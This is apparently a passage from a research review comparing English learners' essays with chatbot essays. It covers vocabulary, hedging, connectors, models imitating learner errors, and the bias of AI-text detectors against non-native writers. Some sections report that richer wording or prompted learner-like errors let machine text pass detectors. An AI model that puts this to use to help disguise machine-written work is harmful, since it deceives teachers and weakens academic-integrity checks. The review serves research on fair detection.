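Other studies compare models with native speakers only. Fujiwara used the native speakers' essays in ICNALE. Feng Jiang and Ken Hyland published five studies of British students' essays from LOCNESS, and Hyland (2026) summarises them in *Rethinking AI in Writing Pedagogy*. All five use the same 145 student essays and 145 ChatGPT essays, so they do not independently confirm one another.

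| Study | Student essays | Model essays | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fredrick and Craven | 50, mainly by Arabic and Urdu speakers | 50 by GPT-4 Turbo | Timed class essay |
| Zhang and Crosthwaite | 30, various L1s, B2 to C1 | 30 by ChatGPT-3.5 | Coursework, about 1,000 words |
| Bagni | 58 by students in Italy, around B1+ | 12 by ChatGPT 4.0 and DeepSeek-V3 | Exam essay, about 200 words |
| Kendro and colleagues | 120 by L1 and 120 by L2 writers | 120 by ChatGPT-3.5, 4, 4.5 and o4-mini | One TOEFL question, at least 250 words |
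| Fujiwara | 400 by native speakers | 100 by GPT-3.5 | ICNALE's two topics, 200 to 300 words |
| Jiang and Hyland | 145 by British students | 145 by GPT-4 | Argumentative essay, about 500 words |

None of these studies uses the learner essays in ICLE, and no published study seems to compare them with model essays. Such a study would be fairly easy, since many ICLE essays answer set titles that a researcher could give to a model. It could show whether a difference between models and learners holds across 25 first languages.

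### Errors

Etaat compared 80 essays by intermediate learners with 80 AI-generated ones and found four times as many surface errors in the learners' essays, mostly in spelling and style. In Dupont and Granger's data, native-speaking American students mispunctuated *however* about as often as learners did, so unedited essays by either group probably contain more errors than a model's.

Correct English is poor evidence of machine writing, because advanced learners write it and spell-checkers remove some errors. Bagni nevertheless cites two studies in which teachers tended to take the absence of typical learner errors as proof of AI. Errors do not prove that a person composed the text either. Bagni set aside 16 further exam essays that had little to do with the course and contained glaring mistakes in otherwise polished academic English. He suspected that the students had copied them carelessly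 from a chatbot.

### Lexical diversity

Kendro and colleagues measured lexical diversity by counting the different words in every run of 50 consecutive words and averaging the counts, so that text length would not distort the score. All eight groups of human writers, from L2 writers with a high-school education to L1 writers with doctorates, averaged between 38.3 and 38.7 different words. ChatGPT-3.5 averaged 41.3, ChatGPT-4 averaged 41.5, ChatGPT-4.5 averaged 44.2 and o4-mini averaged 45.0. The difference between people and models accounted for 57 per cent of the variation in this score (a partial eta squared of 0.571). The models also repeated words within 20 words less often than people did, and this difference accounted for 61 per cent of the variation in that measure.

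The eight human groups did not differ significantly. This is surprising because lexical diversity generally rises with proficiency. Kendro and colleagues suggest that the general question gave stronger writers little chance to show their vocabulary, and that a flat payment may have encouraged everyone to finish quickly. Their L2 writers, half of whom had a master's degree or a doctorate, may also have been more proficient than the students in most learner corpora.

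Fredrick and Craven found a gap in the same direction with weaker writers. They used MTLD, which is roughly the average length of a stretch of text before repetition lowers its type-token ratio below a fixed level. ChatGPT scored 118 and the students 67.

Other studies disagree. Yildiz Durak and colleagues (2025), whom Fredrick and Craven cite, found human writing more diverse than that of ChatGPT, Gemini and BingAI. Kendro and colleagues list several studies with lower or mixed results for ChatGPT. There are four likely reasons for the conflict:

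- **Model version.** Older versions often scored below people and newer ones above them. Wen and Laporte (2025) found ChatGPT-3.5 less diverse than human storytellers and ChatGPT-4 more so. Version cannot be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT-3.5 scored above people on the TOEFL question.
- **Text length.** The models on the TOEFL question wrote between 350 and 543 words on average, against about 270 for people. Because the plain type-token ratio depends on length, a study that used it on such different texts would underrate the models.
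- **Measure.** Fujiwara calculated one ratio for each whole collection and found 5.5 different words per hundred for GPT-3.5 and 6.2 for native speakers. A larger collection normally has a lower ratio, yet the native speakers' was higher although their collection was more than twice as large. GPT-3.5 was therefore reusing the same words from one essay to the next, which a measure within single essays would miss.
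- **Prompt.** Jiang and Hyland's GPT-4 essays contained more different words than the British students' essays (7,164 against 6,975), although the model wrote slightly less. Their prompts asked for as many as 16 essays on a topic at once, which may have pushed the model to vary its wording, while Fujiwara requested essays one at a time.

The results agree best for single essays by newer models, which use more varied words than essays by people. Model text can be varied and still have low perplexity. For example, a model can avoid repeating *important* by writing *crucial* and then *essential*, and each of these may be a highly probable word in its place. A learner who repeats *important* three times also writes predictably, but with less variety. Lexical diversity would therefore distinguish the two texts where perplexity might not.

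### Sentence structure and noun phrases

A T-unit is a main clause with its subordinate clauses. The students in the United Arab Emirates wrote T-units of 23.6 words on average, against 15.9 for ChatGPT, but ChatGPT used more subordinate clauses per T-unit, 0.75 against 0.57. Fredrick and Craven attribute the students' longer units to run-on sentences, weak punctuation and strings of clauses joined by *and*, *but* or *so*. Etaat likewise found deeper sentence structures in model essays than in those of intermediate learners. Average length is therefore a misleading measure, since long sentences can be a sign of poor control. Subordination is a better measure, but it mainly reflects proficiency, which native students and advanced learners also have.

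None of these studies measured how much sentence length varies within an essay, although machine prose is often described as having sentences of similar length. The published averages do not show this variation, since an essay with sentences of 18, 20 and 22 words has the same average as one with sentences of 5, 15 and 40. Run-on sentences might make sentence length vary more in learners' essays than in a model's, while a beginner who writes only short, simple sentences might vary it very little.

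Models also put more of their meaning into nouns. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (Colando, Franke and colleagues, 2026) lists five studies that found more nominalisations in model text than in human text. A nominalisation is a noun made from a verb or an adjective, such as *commitment* from *commit*. Hyland reports a related difference between ChatGPT and British students. ChatGPT's recurring three-word sequences were mostly built on a noun and a preposition, such as *the role of*, while the students used more sequences that contain a clause.

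French-speaking learners underuse nouns and prepositions compared with native students, so models probably differ from intermediate learners even more than from native students. Colando and colleagues also found that model style overlaps with expert style. Between 2021 and 2025, 1,619 reports by statistics students at an American university became more similar to both model writing and the writing of professional statisticians. A second-language writer who has learned to write dense academic prose could therefore resemble a model more than a less skilled classmate does.

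### Connectors

The results for connectors conflict unless the types are counted separately. Bagni counted 17.2 transitions per thousand words in learner essays and 10.8 in model essays, but his category includes everyday conjunctions such as *and* and *but*. In the argument essays, 15 of the 20 learners used *because*, 24 times in all, and none of the four model essays used it. Fujiwara found a similar gap with native speakers, who used *if* 551 times in 400 essays, while GPT-3.5 used it once in 100. This may be partly because GPT-3.5 always argued for part-time jobs and against smoking in restaurants, and seldom considered what would follow if things were otherwise.

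Formal connectors that add a point show the opposite pattern. Hyland notes that ChatGPT relies heavily on *moreover* and *in addition*, and in *Rhetorical distinctions* (2025) he and Jiang found that ChatGPT used transitions to keep its essays clear and coherent. But French-speaking learners were in the habit of using *moreover* decades before chatbots, so a teacher who treats the word as a sign of ChatGPT may be reacting to a learner's own writing.

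Etaat found that learner and model essays had similar patterns of cohesion, which may be because a general score averages over these opposite tendencies.

### Recurring words and phrases

GPT-3.5 used the same few patterns for many sentences, such as "A can help B do C" and "A can lead to B". Fujiwara found that *can* appeared 16 times per thousand words in GPT-3.5's essays, about three times the native speakers' rate.

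Zhang and Crosthwaite found similar repetition when they compared ChatGPT-3.5 essays with essays by second-language writers. *Mental health* occurs 57 times in the model's essays and 7 times in the students', even though both sets cover the same 30 topics and the model's set is about a quarter shorter. *Crucial role* occurs 19 times. Given the identical topics and lower word count, the higher counts more plausibly show that the model repeated itself than that it covered a wider range of subjects, as Zhang and Crosthwaite suggest.

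They also ranked single words by log odds ratio, the natural logarithm of the ratio between a word's odds in one set and its odds in the other. *Crucial* scored 1.44, so its odds were about four times as high in the ChatGPT essays. *Play* scored 2.95, or about 19 times as high, perhaps because of the phrase *play a role*. The words typical of the students included *different*, *possible* and *instance*, but also *seafood* and *Japan*, which come from the topics the students had chosen.

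The comparison with native students is less clear. In *Does ChatGPT argue like students?* (Jiang and Hyland, 2024), GPT-4 used fewer recurring three-word sequences overall than British students, but more standardised ones. Repetition does not separate models from learners very well, since Durrant and Schmitt's non-native writers also reused collocations more than native writers did. Models and learners differ in which phrases they repeat, and this changes quickly. Mak and Walasek (2025), cited by Colando and colleagues, tracked eight words linked to ChatGPT, including *crucial* and *delve*, in British psychology students' reports. The words became much more common between 2023 and 2024, then declined in 2025, possibly because students were trying to hide their use of AI.

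### Hedges and boosters

Hedges, such as *perhaps* or *in my view*, weaken a claim, and boosters, such as *certainly*, strengthen it. In *Taking a stance* (2026), Jiang and Hyland found that GPT-4's essays had 65 per cent fewer hedges than the British students' essays (7.5 per thousand words against 21.3) and 69 per cent fewer boosters (3.1 against 9.9). They think the students may have overused both, since the students used them far more often than writers of research articles do.

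Bagni reports the opposite for hedges. His learners used 7.3 per thousand words and the models 10.8. The models' total was only 29, however, and the log-likelihood test described earlier gives about 3.2 for this difference, short of the 3.84 needed for significance. The type of essay also matters:

| Essay type | Hedges per thousand words, learners | Hedges per thousand words, models |
|---|---|---|
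| Compare and contrast | 2.4 | 11.2 |
| Argument | 11.4 | 5.9 |
| Discussion | 8.1 | 14.9 |

In the argument essays, the type closest to Jiang and Hyland's, the models hedged less than the learners, just as GPT-4 hedged less than the British students. The model figure is based on only five hedges, so it is weak support. Still, essay type seems to explain the conflict better than a general tendency of models to be cautious. Mizumoto and colleagues' students used more expressions of uncertainty than ChatGPT, which fits this explanation if their essays were argumentative.

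Learners and models may both hedge less than native students. The Italian students' hedging rate in argument essays, 11.4 per thousand, is about half the British students' rate. This is consistent with Hyland and Milton's finding that learners struggle to express the right degree of certainty. The two sets of essays differ in length and topic, so the comparison is rough.

The results for boosters are more consistent. Bagni's learners used 5.8 per thousand words and the models used 1.9, which is proportionally about the same gap as between British students and GPT-4. The models therefore wrote with less emphasis than either group of students.

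### The writer and the reader

The most consistent difference between the models and students is that the models seldom refer to themselves or address the reader. GPT-4 referred to itself six times in 145 essays, while the British students referred to themselves 250 times. Bagni's learners referred to themselves 5.9 times per thousand words and the models 1.1 times. Three of the four model argument essays had only one self-mention each, to agree with the title. In Fujiwara's results, the pronoun *I* appears in 97 of GPT-3.5's 100 essays and in 92 per cent of the native speakers', but the model used it on average 1.4 times per essay and the native speakers 4.7 times.

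Learners also address the reader much more than models do. In *A Corpus-Based Comparison of Interactional Patterns in EFL Student and LLM-Generated Essays*, Bagni (2026) counted 279 uses of pronouns such as *you* and the inclusive *we* in 58 learner essays and none in 12 model essays. *We* alone occurs in 40 of the learner essays. Questions to the reader appear in the essays of 12 learners and in one model essay. In *Does ChatGPT write like a student?*, Jiang and Hyland (2024) compared native students with GPT-4. They counted 17.0 devices that engage the reader per thousand words for the students and 5.4 for the model, which used especially few questions and personal asides.

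Part of Bagni's gap comes from the instructions. He had told his students to write personally and to disregard textbook advice on impersonal style, while the models received only the title and a word count. He also removed essays he judged to be copied. If he mistook an honest but impersonal essay for a copied one, removing it would have made the remaining essays more personal than the class's writing as a whole. The British essays avoid this second problem because they were written long before ChatGPT, and they still show a large gap.

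### What each signal separates

| Signal | Models compared with learners | Models compared with native students | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| References to the writer | Fewer | Fewer | Models from all students |
| Addressing or questioning the reader | Far fewer | Fewer | Models from all students |
| Boosters | Fewer | Fewer | Models from all students |
| *Because*, *if* and similar conjunctions | Fewer | Fewer | Models from all students |
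| Lexical diversity within an essay | Higher in most studies | Higher for newer models | Models from all students, on recent evidence |
| Errors | Fewer | Probably fewer | Polished from unpolished writing |
| Subordinate clauses | More | Not compared | Polished from unpolished writing |
| Noun-heavy phrasing | More | More | Partly models from students, partly skilled from unskilled writers |
| *Moreover* and similar connectors | Unclear | More | Learners and models on the same side, at least for French speakers |
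| Hedges | Depends on essay type | Fewer | Learners and models probably on the same side |
| Recurring word sequences | Repeated more by GPT-3.5 | Fewer but more rigid for GPT-4 | Unsettled |
| Variation in sentence length | Not measured | Not measured | Unknown |

The signals at the top of the table mostly concern how writers present themselves, and a user can change them with a sentence in the prompt. Models also write differently when asked to write as a learner, so the table describes only their default output.

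### Weaknesses in the designs

Most of the samples are small; Bagni's 12 model essays, for example, contain 2,678 tokens. Each study also used a narrow set of models. The newest models compared with learners date from around early 2025, and students now have access to much newer ones. Kendro and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4.5 and o4-mini differed more from people than ChatGPT-3.5 and 4 did, but this trend may not have continued.

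These comparisons are also limited because each study uses a single default prompt, while students can ask for a simpler style, paste in their notes or request several drafts. In Jiang and Hyland's work, even the wording of the default prompt is uncertain. Three papers on the same ChatGPT essays describe the role given to the model as an expert in academic writing, as someone competent in academic writing, and as a competent university-student writer. An expert and a student might write with different degrees of confidence. Hyland also states that the model generated each essay independently, although the quoted prompt asks for 16 essays together. If the essays came in batches, those in the same batch may resemble one another, and the very large log-likelihood values would overstate the evidence.

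Kendro and colleagues collected their student essays online around the time ChatGPT-4.5 came out, so some participants could have used a chatbot. The human scores are so far from the models' scores that few participants can have done so, but it is less certain that people wrote these essays than it is for a corpus written in secure test centres in 2006.

### From a group average to a single essay

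Two groups can differ greatly even when many individuals do not fit the pattern. Only one of Fujiwara's 100 GPT-3.5 essays contains *if*. A rule that labelled every essay without the word as machine-generated would have been right about the other 99. But 105 of the 400 native speakers did not use the word either, so the rule would have mislabelled 26 per cent of their essays. Similarly, 12 of Bagni's 58 learners never addressed the reader, and a rule based on that feature, the strongest signal in his study, would have a false positive rate of 21 per cent.

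How accurately lexical diversity identifies machine-generated essays depends on the model. The human writers on the TOEFL question averaged about 38.5 different words per 50, with a standard deviation of about 1.9. ChatGPT-3.5 averaged 41.3, with a standard deviation of 0.6. If the scores are normally distributed, flagging every essay above 40.1 would catch about 98 per cent of the ChatGPT-3.5 essays and wrongly flag about a fifth of the human ones. For o4-mini, a threshold of 43.7 would catch the same share and wrongly flag only about 3 in 1,000 human essays. But that higher threshold would miss practically every ChatGPT-3.5 essay, and a teacher does not know which model a student may have used.

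Combining several measures works better. Kendro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups by the widest possible margin, on four measures of lexical diversity that do not depend on length. It correctly classified 70 of 72 unseen essays (97.2 per cent) as human or machine-written, mislabelling one of each. The same method could not tell L1 from L2 writers. It classified 24 of 54 correctly, and guessing would average 27. This is encouraging for second-language writers because it suggests that a classifier can use features on which they do not differ from native speakers.

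However, the test included only 46 human essays, and one false positive among 46 is compatible with a true rate between almost zero and about 11 per cent. The training and test essays also all answered the same question, and the model essays all came from the same four versions of ChatGPT, so the classifier was never tested on an unfamiliar topic or model. The L2 writers' CEFR levels were unknown, so it is unclear whether their good result would hold for intermediate students.

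## Whether models can imitate learner language

Model essays contain few errors by default, but a user can ask a model to make errors, so a misspelt word or a missing article doesn't prove that a learner wrote an essay. Some researchers do this to get sample essays for training automatic graders or simulated students for training tutoring software. In 2025 and 2026, several of them compared the results with real student writing.

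The claim that models can produce the kinds of errors learners make is much weaker than the claim that they reproduce the whole pattern found in real learners, in which the number and types of errors vary with the writer's L1, level and choice of sentence structure. *Exploiting the English Grammar Profile for L2 grammatical analysis with LLMs* (2026) shows that learners at A2 often attempt constructions they cannot yet control, while learners at B2 and above attempt harder ones and still get some wrong. An imitation with the right number of errors in very simple sentences would not reproduce this pattern.

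### Measuring a match

The most direct method is to tag the errors in both sets of essays and compare the tags. ERRANT, a program that many of these researchers use, compares each essay with a corrected version and labels every difference by type. Researchers can then compare the mix of error types with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), and the amount of error with the Bray–Curtis dissimilarity (BC):

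$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{BC} = \frac{\sum_i |a_i-b_i|}{\sum_i (a_i+b_i)}$$

Here $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the shares of error type $i$ in the two sets of essays, $M_i$ is the average of the two shares, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the rates at which the error occurs. Both measures are 0 for a perfect match and at most 1.

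Suppose learners make four article errors, two tense errors and two spelling errors per 100 words, and a model imitating them makes eight, four and four. The mix is identical, so the JSD is 0, although the model makes twice as many errors. The BC is 8/24, or 0.33. A large difference in the mix can also produce a small JSD. If half the learners' errors involve articles and a quarter involve spelling, and the model reverses these shares, the JSD is only about 0.06.

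Level classifiers are programs trained on human-graded essays to grade new ones. A researcher can prompt a language model to write a B1 essay and check whether the classifier grades it B1, or train a classifier on simulated essays and test it on real ones. However, a classifier may not work well on essays unlike those it was trained on. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) found that classifiers trained on a language model's internal representations did not generalize from one learner corpus to another.

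Native language identification, in which a program guesses a writer's first language from a text in their second, is the natural way to test whether imitations of learner language show the influence of the L1. The program usually chooses among the 11 first languages in TOEFL11, as in *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models* (2023), so random guessing would be right about 9 per cent of the time. The program relies on spelling, word choice, syntax and grammatical errors. The prompts in *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition* (2025) also tell it to disregard names, places and cultural references. This matters for simulated learners because a model told to write as a Korean student might mention Seoul, and the program could then guess correctly without any evidence from the language.

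Researchers already use such programs to measure how much of the L1 remains in a text. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) applies them to the titles and abstracts of academic papers from three periods, on the reasoning that lower accuracy after chatbots appeared would mean that fewer traces of the L1 survive. No published study seems to have applied them to essays that models wrote in imitation of learners. If the imitation were good, the programs would identify each L1 about as accurately as they do in real learners' essays. Higher accuracy would suggest that the model had exaggerated the typical errors.

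### Producing errors

*How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) reports that models can imitate beginners who spell English by the rules of their own language. A model imitating a Polish speaker wrote "Translejt de following lajn from English tu Chinese". The researchers judged by eye that such errors were plausible but did not compare them with a corpus.

Kharlamova and Proskurina (2026) trained models to generate errors typical of Russian speakers of English. Their dataset, RILEC, has over 18,000 sentences and combines these and other artificial errors with real ones annotated by experts. The artificial errors significantly improved a program's ability to find errors in essays by Russian speakers, so they must resemble the real ones to some extent.

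A rule-based program can match the types of error learners make without a language model. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) uses one to insert article, preposition, verb and spelling errors into correct text in the proportions found in learner corpora. Its output would resemble learner writing in a comparison of those four types, but the errors could fall where no learner would make them. *BLiSS 1.0* (2025), a test for language models, addresses this problem by pairing learners' real errors with artificial ones in other positions.

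Models may not make errors if the prompt specifies only an education level. Wu (2025), in *A Corpus-Based Multidimensional Analysis*, had GPT-4 write 60 compositions on tasks for primary, secondary and university students, and compared them with 60 by Chinese learners. GPT-4 made almost no errors at any level. The samples are small, but the result suggests that in a fair test of imitation, the prompt has to request learner language explicitly.

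### The amount and mix of errors

Matta, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dango*, told GPT-4o, GPT-5.5 and a small Japanese model to write English as Japanese learners would, and gave the two GPT models a description of typical Japanese influences. They also built a model of their own, Dango, which learned Japanese from text with most of the English removed and then studied English through textbook-style lessons written in Japanese. Another language model marked seven features in the output, such as verb tense and quantifiers, and judged whether each use was correct. The researchers did the same for ICNALE essays by Japanese learners. Lower figures in the table mean a closer match:

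| Model | How often each feature occurs (JSD) | Mix of errors (JSD) | Error rates (BC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | 0.037 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.008 | 0.019 | 0.19 |
| Small Japanese model | 0.035 | 0.066 | 0.85 |
| Dango | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.25 |

GPT-4o used the features about as often as the learners did but got them wrong far more often. The small Japanese model rarely made grammatical errors even when told to. GPT-5.5 came closest to the learners' error rates, without special training.

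This is the best result for a prompted model, but the test was fairly lenient. The seven features don't include spelling or article use, although Matta and colleagues give missing articles as a typical error of Japanese speakers. The models also translated Japanese sentences, while the learners wrote essays on ICNALE's two topics. Translation may make Japanese influence more likely, and different subject matter can change which features appear.

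Prompted models do less well at imitating particular people. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored how closely simulated essays matched the error rate and types of error of each of 15 learners from EFCAMDAT, a large collection of learners' essays with teachers' corrections. GPT-5.4, which had each learner's profile in its prompt, scored 0.514, almost the same as a small open model with no relevant training (0.513). GPT-4o scored 0.472. Training the small model on other learners' essays and then on the individual's own raised its score to 0.562, a modest gain that required records of the learner's earlier writing.

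### Dependence on the first language

In *Can LLMs Simulate L2-English Dialogue?*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on interviews instead of essays. They told each model to answer as a speaker of one of seven Asian languages, and gave it notes on that language and sample conversations with English translations. They then measured how much the model's use of eight features differed from that of real ICNALE interviewees with the same L1, and repeated the test without giving the model the information about the L1.

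The information brought GPT-4o closer to the real speakers in 45 of the 56 combinations of language and feature. It made the match worse for quantifiers and numerals in all seven languages. These results measure how often a feature occurs, so they show little about whether speakers use it correctly. GPT-4o also did the annotation, and people who checked a sample found it 84 per cent accurate.

To show that a model's English depends on the L1, researchers also need to compare it with learners who have other L1s. Otherwise the model might only be imitating Asian learners in general. Matta and colleagues made this check on Dango, with mixed results:

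| ICNALE essays by speakers of | How often each feature occurs (JSD) | Mix of errors (JSD) | Error rates (BC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.25 |
| Korean | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.11 |
| Mandarin | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.35 |
| Thai | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.13 |

Dango's choice of features is closest, by a small margin, to that of Japanese speakers. Its mix of errors is closest to that of Korean speakers, which Matta and colleagues explain by the similarity between Japanese and Korean. Linguistic similarity does not explain Dango's error rates, which are closer to those of Thai speakers than to those of Japanese speakers, although Thai is structurally very different from Japanese. Error rates probably depend heavily on proficiency, which varies between the national groups in ICNALE.

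GPT-5.5 may likewise match Japanese learners well because it makes about the right number of errors overall, not because it makes specifically Japanese ones. Native language identification could help determine which explanation is right. *Tracing L1 Interference in English Learner Writing* (2025) describes a suitable corpus, LENS, which has 687 texts by speakers of 15 languages. LENS follows learners over time, so it could also show how L1 influence changes as they improve.

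### Progression across levels

Nguyen (2026), in *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring*, trained an open model, Qwen2-7B, on learner essays with every error tagged. Given an essay question and a level, the model wrote a new essay with its errors tagged, and a program then removed the tags. In most comparisons with real essays at the same level, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the mixes of error types, which is 0 when the mixes are identical, was below 0.25. That is a loose standard, but the divergence was mostly below 0.10 for exam essays from the Cambridge First Certificate.

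The amount of error was less realistic. The simulated essays generally had fewer errors than real ones, and the gap was widest at low levels. At C2, it almost disappeared in essays from the writing-practice website Write & Improve. Because the simulated beginners were too accurate, the simulated learners improved less from level to level than real learners do.

Nguyen also trained a classifier to assign CEFR levels. It graded 73 per cent of real essays correctly when trained on real essays, 70 per cent when trained on the simulated ones, and 59 per cent when trained on essays from a model that had not been given the error tags. The simulated essays were thus nearly as useful as real ones for training the classifier. This does not show that they were indistinguishable from real essays, and Nguyen found repetition and inconsistent meaning in some of them. The model that simulated the essays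 had no information about the writers' L1.

The clearest evidence that models can match one part of the pattern and miss the rest comes from Do, Kontak and Sachan (2026), in *SWIM*. Their essays are by American school students, not by second-language writers, so the results apply to learners only by analogy. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 target scores for content, organisation, spelling and other qualities, with descriptions of strong and weak writing. They also trained small open models on the students' essays, first by imitation and then by rewarding essays that an automatic grader scored close to the target. For essays with low target scores, they found:

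| | Real students | Claude, prompted | Small model, trained by imitation | Small model, also trained with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors per 100 words | 1.04 | 1.15 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Spelling errors per 100 words | 4.22 | 6.31 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Capitalisation errors per 100 words | 0.65 | 12.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Clauses per sentence | 3.15 | 1.52 | 3.51 | 3.45 |

When prompted without sample essays, Claude made about as many grammar errors as the students, but it made 19 times as many capitalisation errors and its sentences had half as many clauses. Weak students make errors when they attempt long sentences, whereas Claude wrote simple sentences and added surface errors to them. With five sample essays in the prompt, Claude's essays matched the target scores better overall, so its errors may have become more realistic too.

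The trained models had the opposite problem: their sentence structure was realistic, but they made almost no errors. Yet the automatic grader gave essays from models trained with rewards scores closer to their targets, on average, than essays from any prompted model. Agreement with a level classifier is therefore poor evidence that a model has reproduced learners' errors.

In these studies, no model has matched learners on all of the amount of error, the types of error, how errors depend on L1 and how they change across levels, and no study has tested all four at once. *Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025) gave learner profiles to 12 open models to test detectors, not the quality of the imitation. The newest models in these comparisons are GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a stronger model could do better.

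### Errors as evidence of authorship

A teacher usually has only one essay to judge, so an imitation can be convincing without reproducing the whole pattern of errors. At the rates in the last table, a 300-word essay by either a weak student or Claude would contain about three grammar errors. Claude's would also contain 38 capitalisation errors, which would look odd, but a student who never uses capitals could make as many.

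In *Non-Nativeness in AI-Generated Writing*, ChatGPT imitated non-native writers under 17 conditions, and an English instructor marked the compositions without knowing their source. The instructor suspected AI in only one composition, because it was so fluent. The others seemed too accurate for a non-native writer, but the instructor attributed this to light correction with software such as Microsoft Word. One marker is too few to estimate how often teachers would be misled.

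How strongly errors suggest that a person wrote an essay depends on how often they occur in learners' essays and in model-written ones. Suppose that 90 per cent of intermediate learners' essays contain noticeable errors, but only 5 per cent of the model-written essays that students hand in do. Errors are then 18 times as common in learners' essays and are good evidence that a person wrote the text. If students began asking models for errors, and 45 per cent of model-written essays contained them, errors would be only twice as common in learners' essays and would be weaker evidence. A teacher who did not know how students were using models could not tell which situation applied.

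Treating errors as proof of human authorship also harms learners who write correctly, because their essays lack the errors that would clear others. With the same invented figures, 95 per cent of model-written essays are error-free, compared with 10 per cent of intermediate learners' essays, so a teacher might reasonably become suspicious of an error-free essay from an intermediate learner. But if 60 per cent of advanced learners' essays are free of noticeable errors, the absence of errors is only weak evidence that an advanced learner didn't write the essay.

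A detector that relies on perplexity may also be more likely to flag learners' writing as machine-generated when it is correct, because it lacks the errors that raise perplexity. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that grammar errors did much to make texts by second-language writers of Czech less predictable. When a language model splits a correctly spelt word into several tokens, the first is often hard to predict but the rest are easy. In a misspelt word, even the later tokens are improbable.

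## Detectors tested on learner essays

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known test of AI-text detectors on second-language writing. In March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release, the researchers ran seven detectors on two sets of essays written by people. The detectors included GPTZero, ZeroGPT, Originality.AI and an OpenAI detector for text from GPT-2, a 2019 language model. One set was 91 TOEFL essays from 2020 or earlier, collected from a Chinese educational forum. The other was 88 essays by American eighth-graders (about 13 or 14 years old) from a competition in automatic essay grading.

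On average, the detectors labelled 61.2 per cent of the TOEFL essays machine-generated, against 5.2 per cent of the eighth-graders' essays. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays, but 89 were flagged by at least one, so the result for most essays depended on the detector. Those 18 essays had significantly lower perplexity than the other 73.

### Changing the word choice

Liang and colleagues suspected that limited vocabulary was the cause. To test this, they asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the average share of flagged essays fell from 61.2 to 11.8 per cent. When they had it simplify the eighth-graders' word choices as if a non-native speaker had written them, the share rose from 5.2 to about 57 per cent. Perplexity rose with the richer wording and fell with the simpler wording.

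The TOEFL half of this experiment is more convincing than the eighth-grade half, because by the end ChatGPT had partly written every essay. A perfect detector might reasonably have flagged them all, so ChatGPT's involvement could explain some of the rise in flags on the eighth-graders' essays, regardless of vocabulary. It cannot explain why the detectors flagged the TOEFL essays far less often after ChatGPT had rewritten them, so word choice must have had a large effect there. This also means that people can get a model's text past detectors of this kind by asking the model for more elaborate wording.

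Liang and colleagues then looked for the same perplexity gap among expert writers, using the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted by ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline fell two months before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts had lower perplexity when their authors worked in countries where English is not the native language (p = 0.035). This comparison is fairer than the one between essays because everyone was doing the same task. But the country where researchers work doesn't reliably indicate their first language. The test was also one-sided, so it counted only differences in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

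### Differences between the two groups

Liang and colleagues call their work a pilot study and list its small samples as a limitation. With 91 essays, a rate of 61 per cent could be off by about ten percentage points in either direction, which is too little to account for the 56-point gap.

The choice of essays is a more serious problem. The two groups differed in first language, age, task and how the researchers obtained their essays. People may post TOEFL essays on a forum because the essays are unusually good or follow a template that other candidates can memorise. Eighth-graders misspell words and change direction without warning, which raises perplexity. The false positive rate might also have been well above 5 per cent for American adults writing TOEFL essays, and below 61 per cent for Chinese eighth-graders. Park and colleagues object on similar grounds to all comparisons between populations,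 because they confound authorship with topic, domain and writing style.

*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian text, raises a related possibility. If writing looks more machine-like when the task is more constrained, part of the gap between two groups may come from the conditions in which each usually writes. Second-language writers, for example, take many timed tests with fixed formats.

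The detectors were also early. Most of the seven relied on GPT-2, and Liang and colleagues warned that results could differ with newer models. They left out DetectGPT, which needed far more computing power and was therefore not in wide use. Liang reprinted the study as a chapter of his doctoral dissertation, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2026), and still concluded that detectors disadvantage non-native English writers. By then, other researchers had tested the claim on different essays, with mixed results.

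### Plain wording and errors

Liang and colleagues explained their result by limited vocabulary, but learners' errors push perplexity the other way. An invented example shows how the two effects compete. Suppose that a language model gives the seven words of "Television has a bad influence on children" probabilities of 0.01, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. The entropy of the sentence is the average of the negative logarithms:

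$$\frac{4.61+2.30+2.30+3.00+1.61+0.22+1.61}{7} \approx 2.24$$

A writer with a larger vocabulary might choose *corrosive* instead of *bad*, and the model might give it a probability of only 0.0005. Another writer might keep *bad* but misspell the noun as *influense*. The model would split the misspelled word into two tokens, *influ* and *ense*, with probabilities of perhaps 0.02 and 0.001.

| Sentence | Entropy | Perplexity |
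|---|---|---|
| Television has a corrosive influence on children | 2.89 | 18 |
| Television has a bad influence on children | 2.24 | 9 |
| Television has a bad influense on children | 3.11 | 22 |

The plain, correct sentence has the lowest entropy and looks most like a model's. A single spelling error more than cancels the effect of the plain adjective, so a detector's result for a whole essay depends on how often each occurs.

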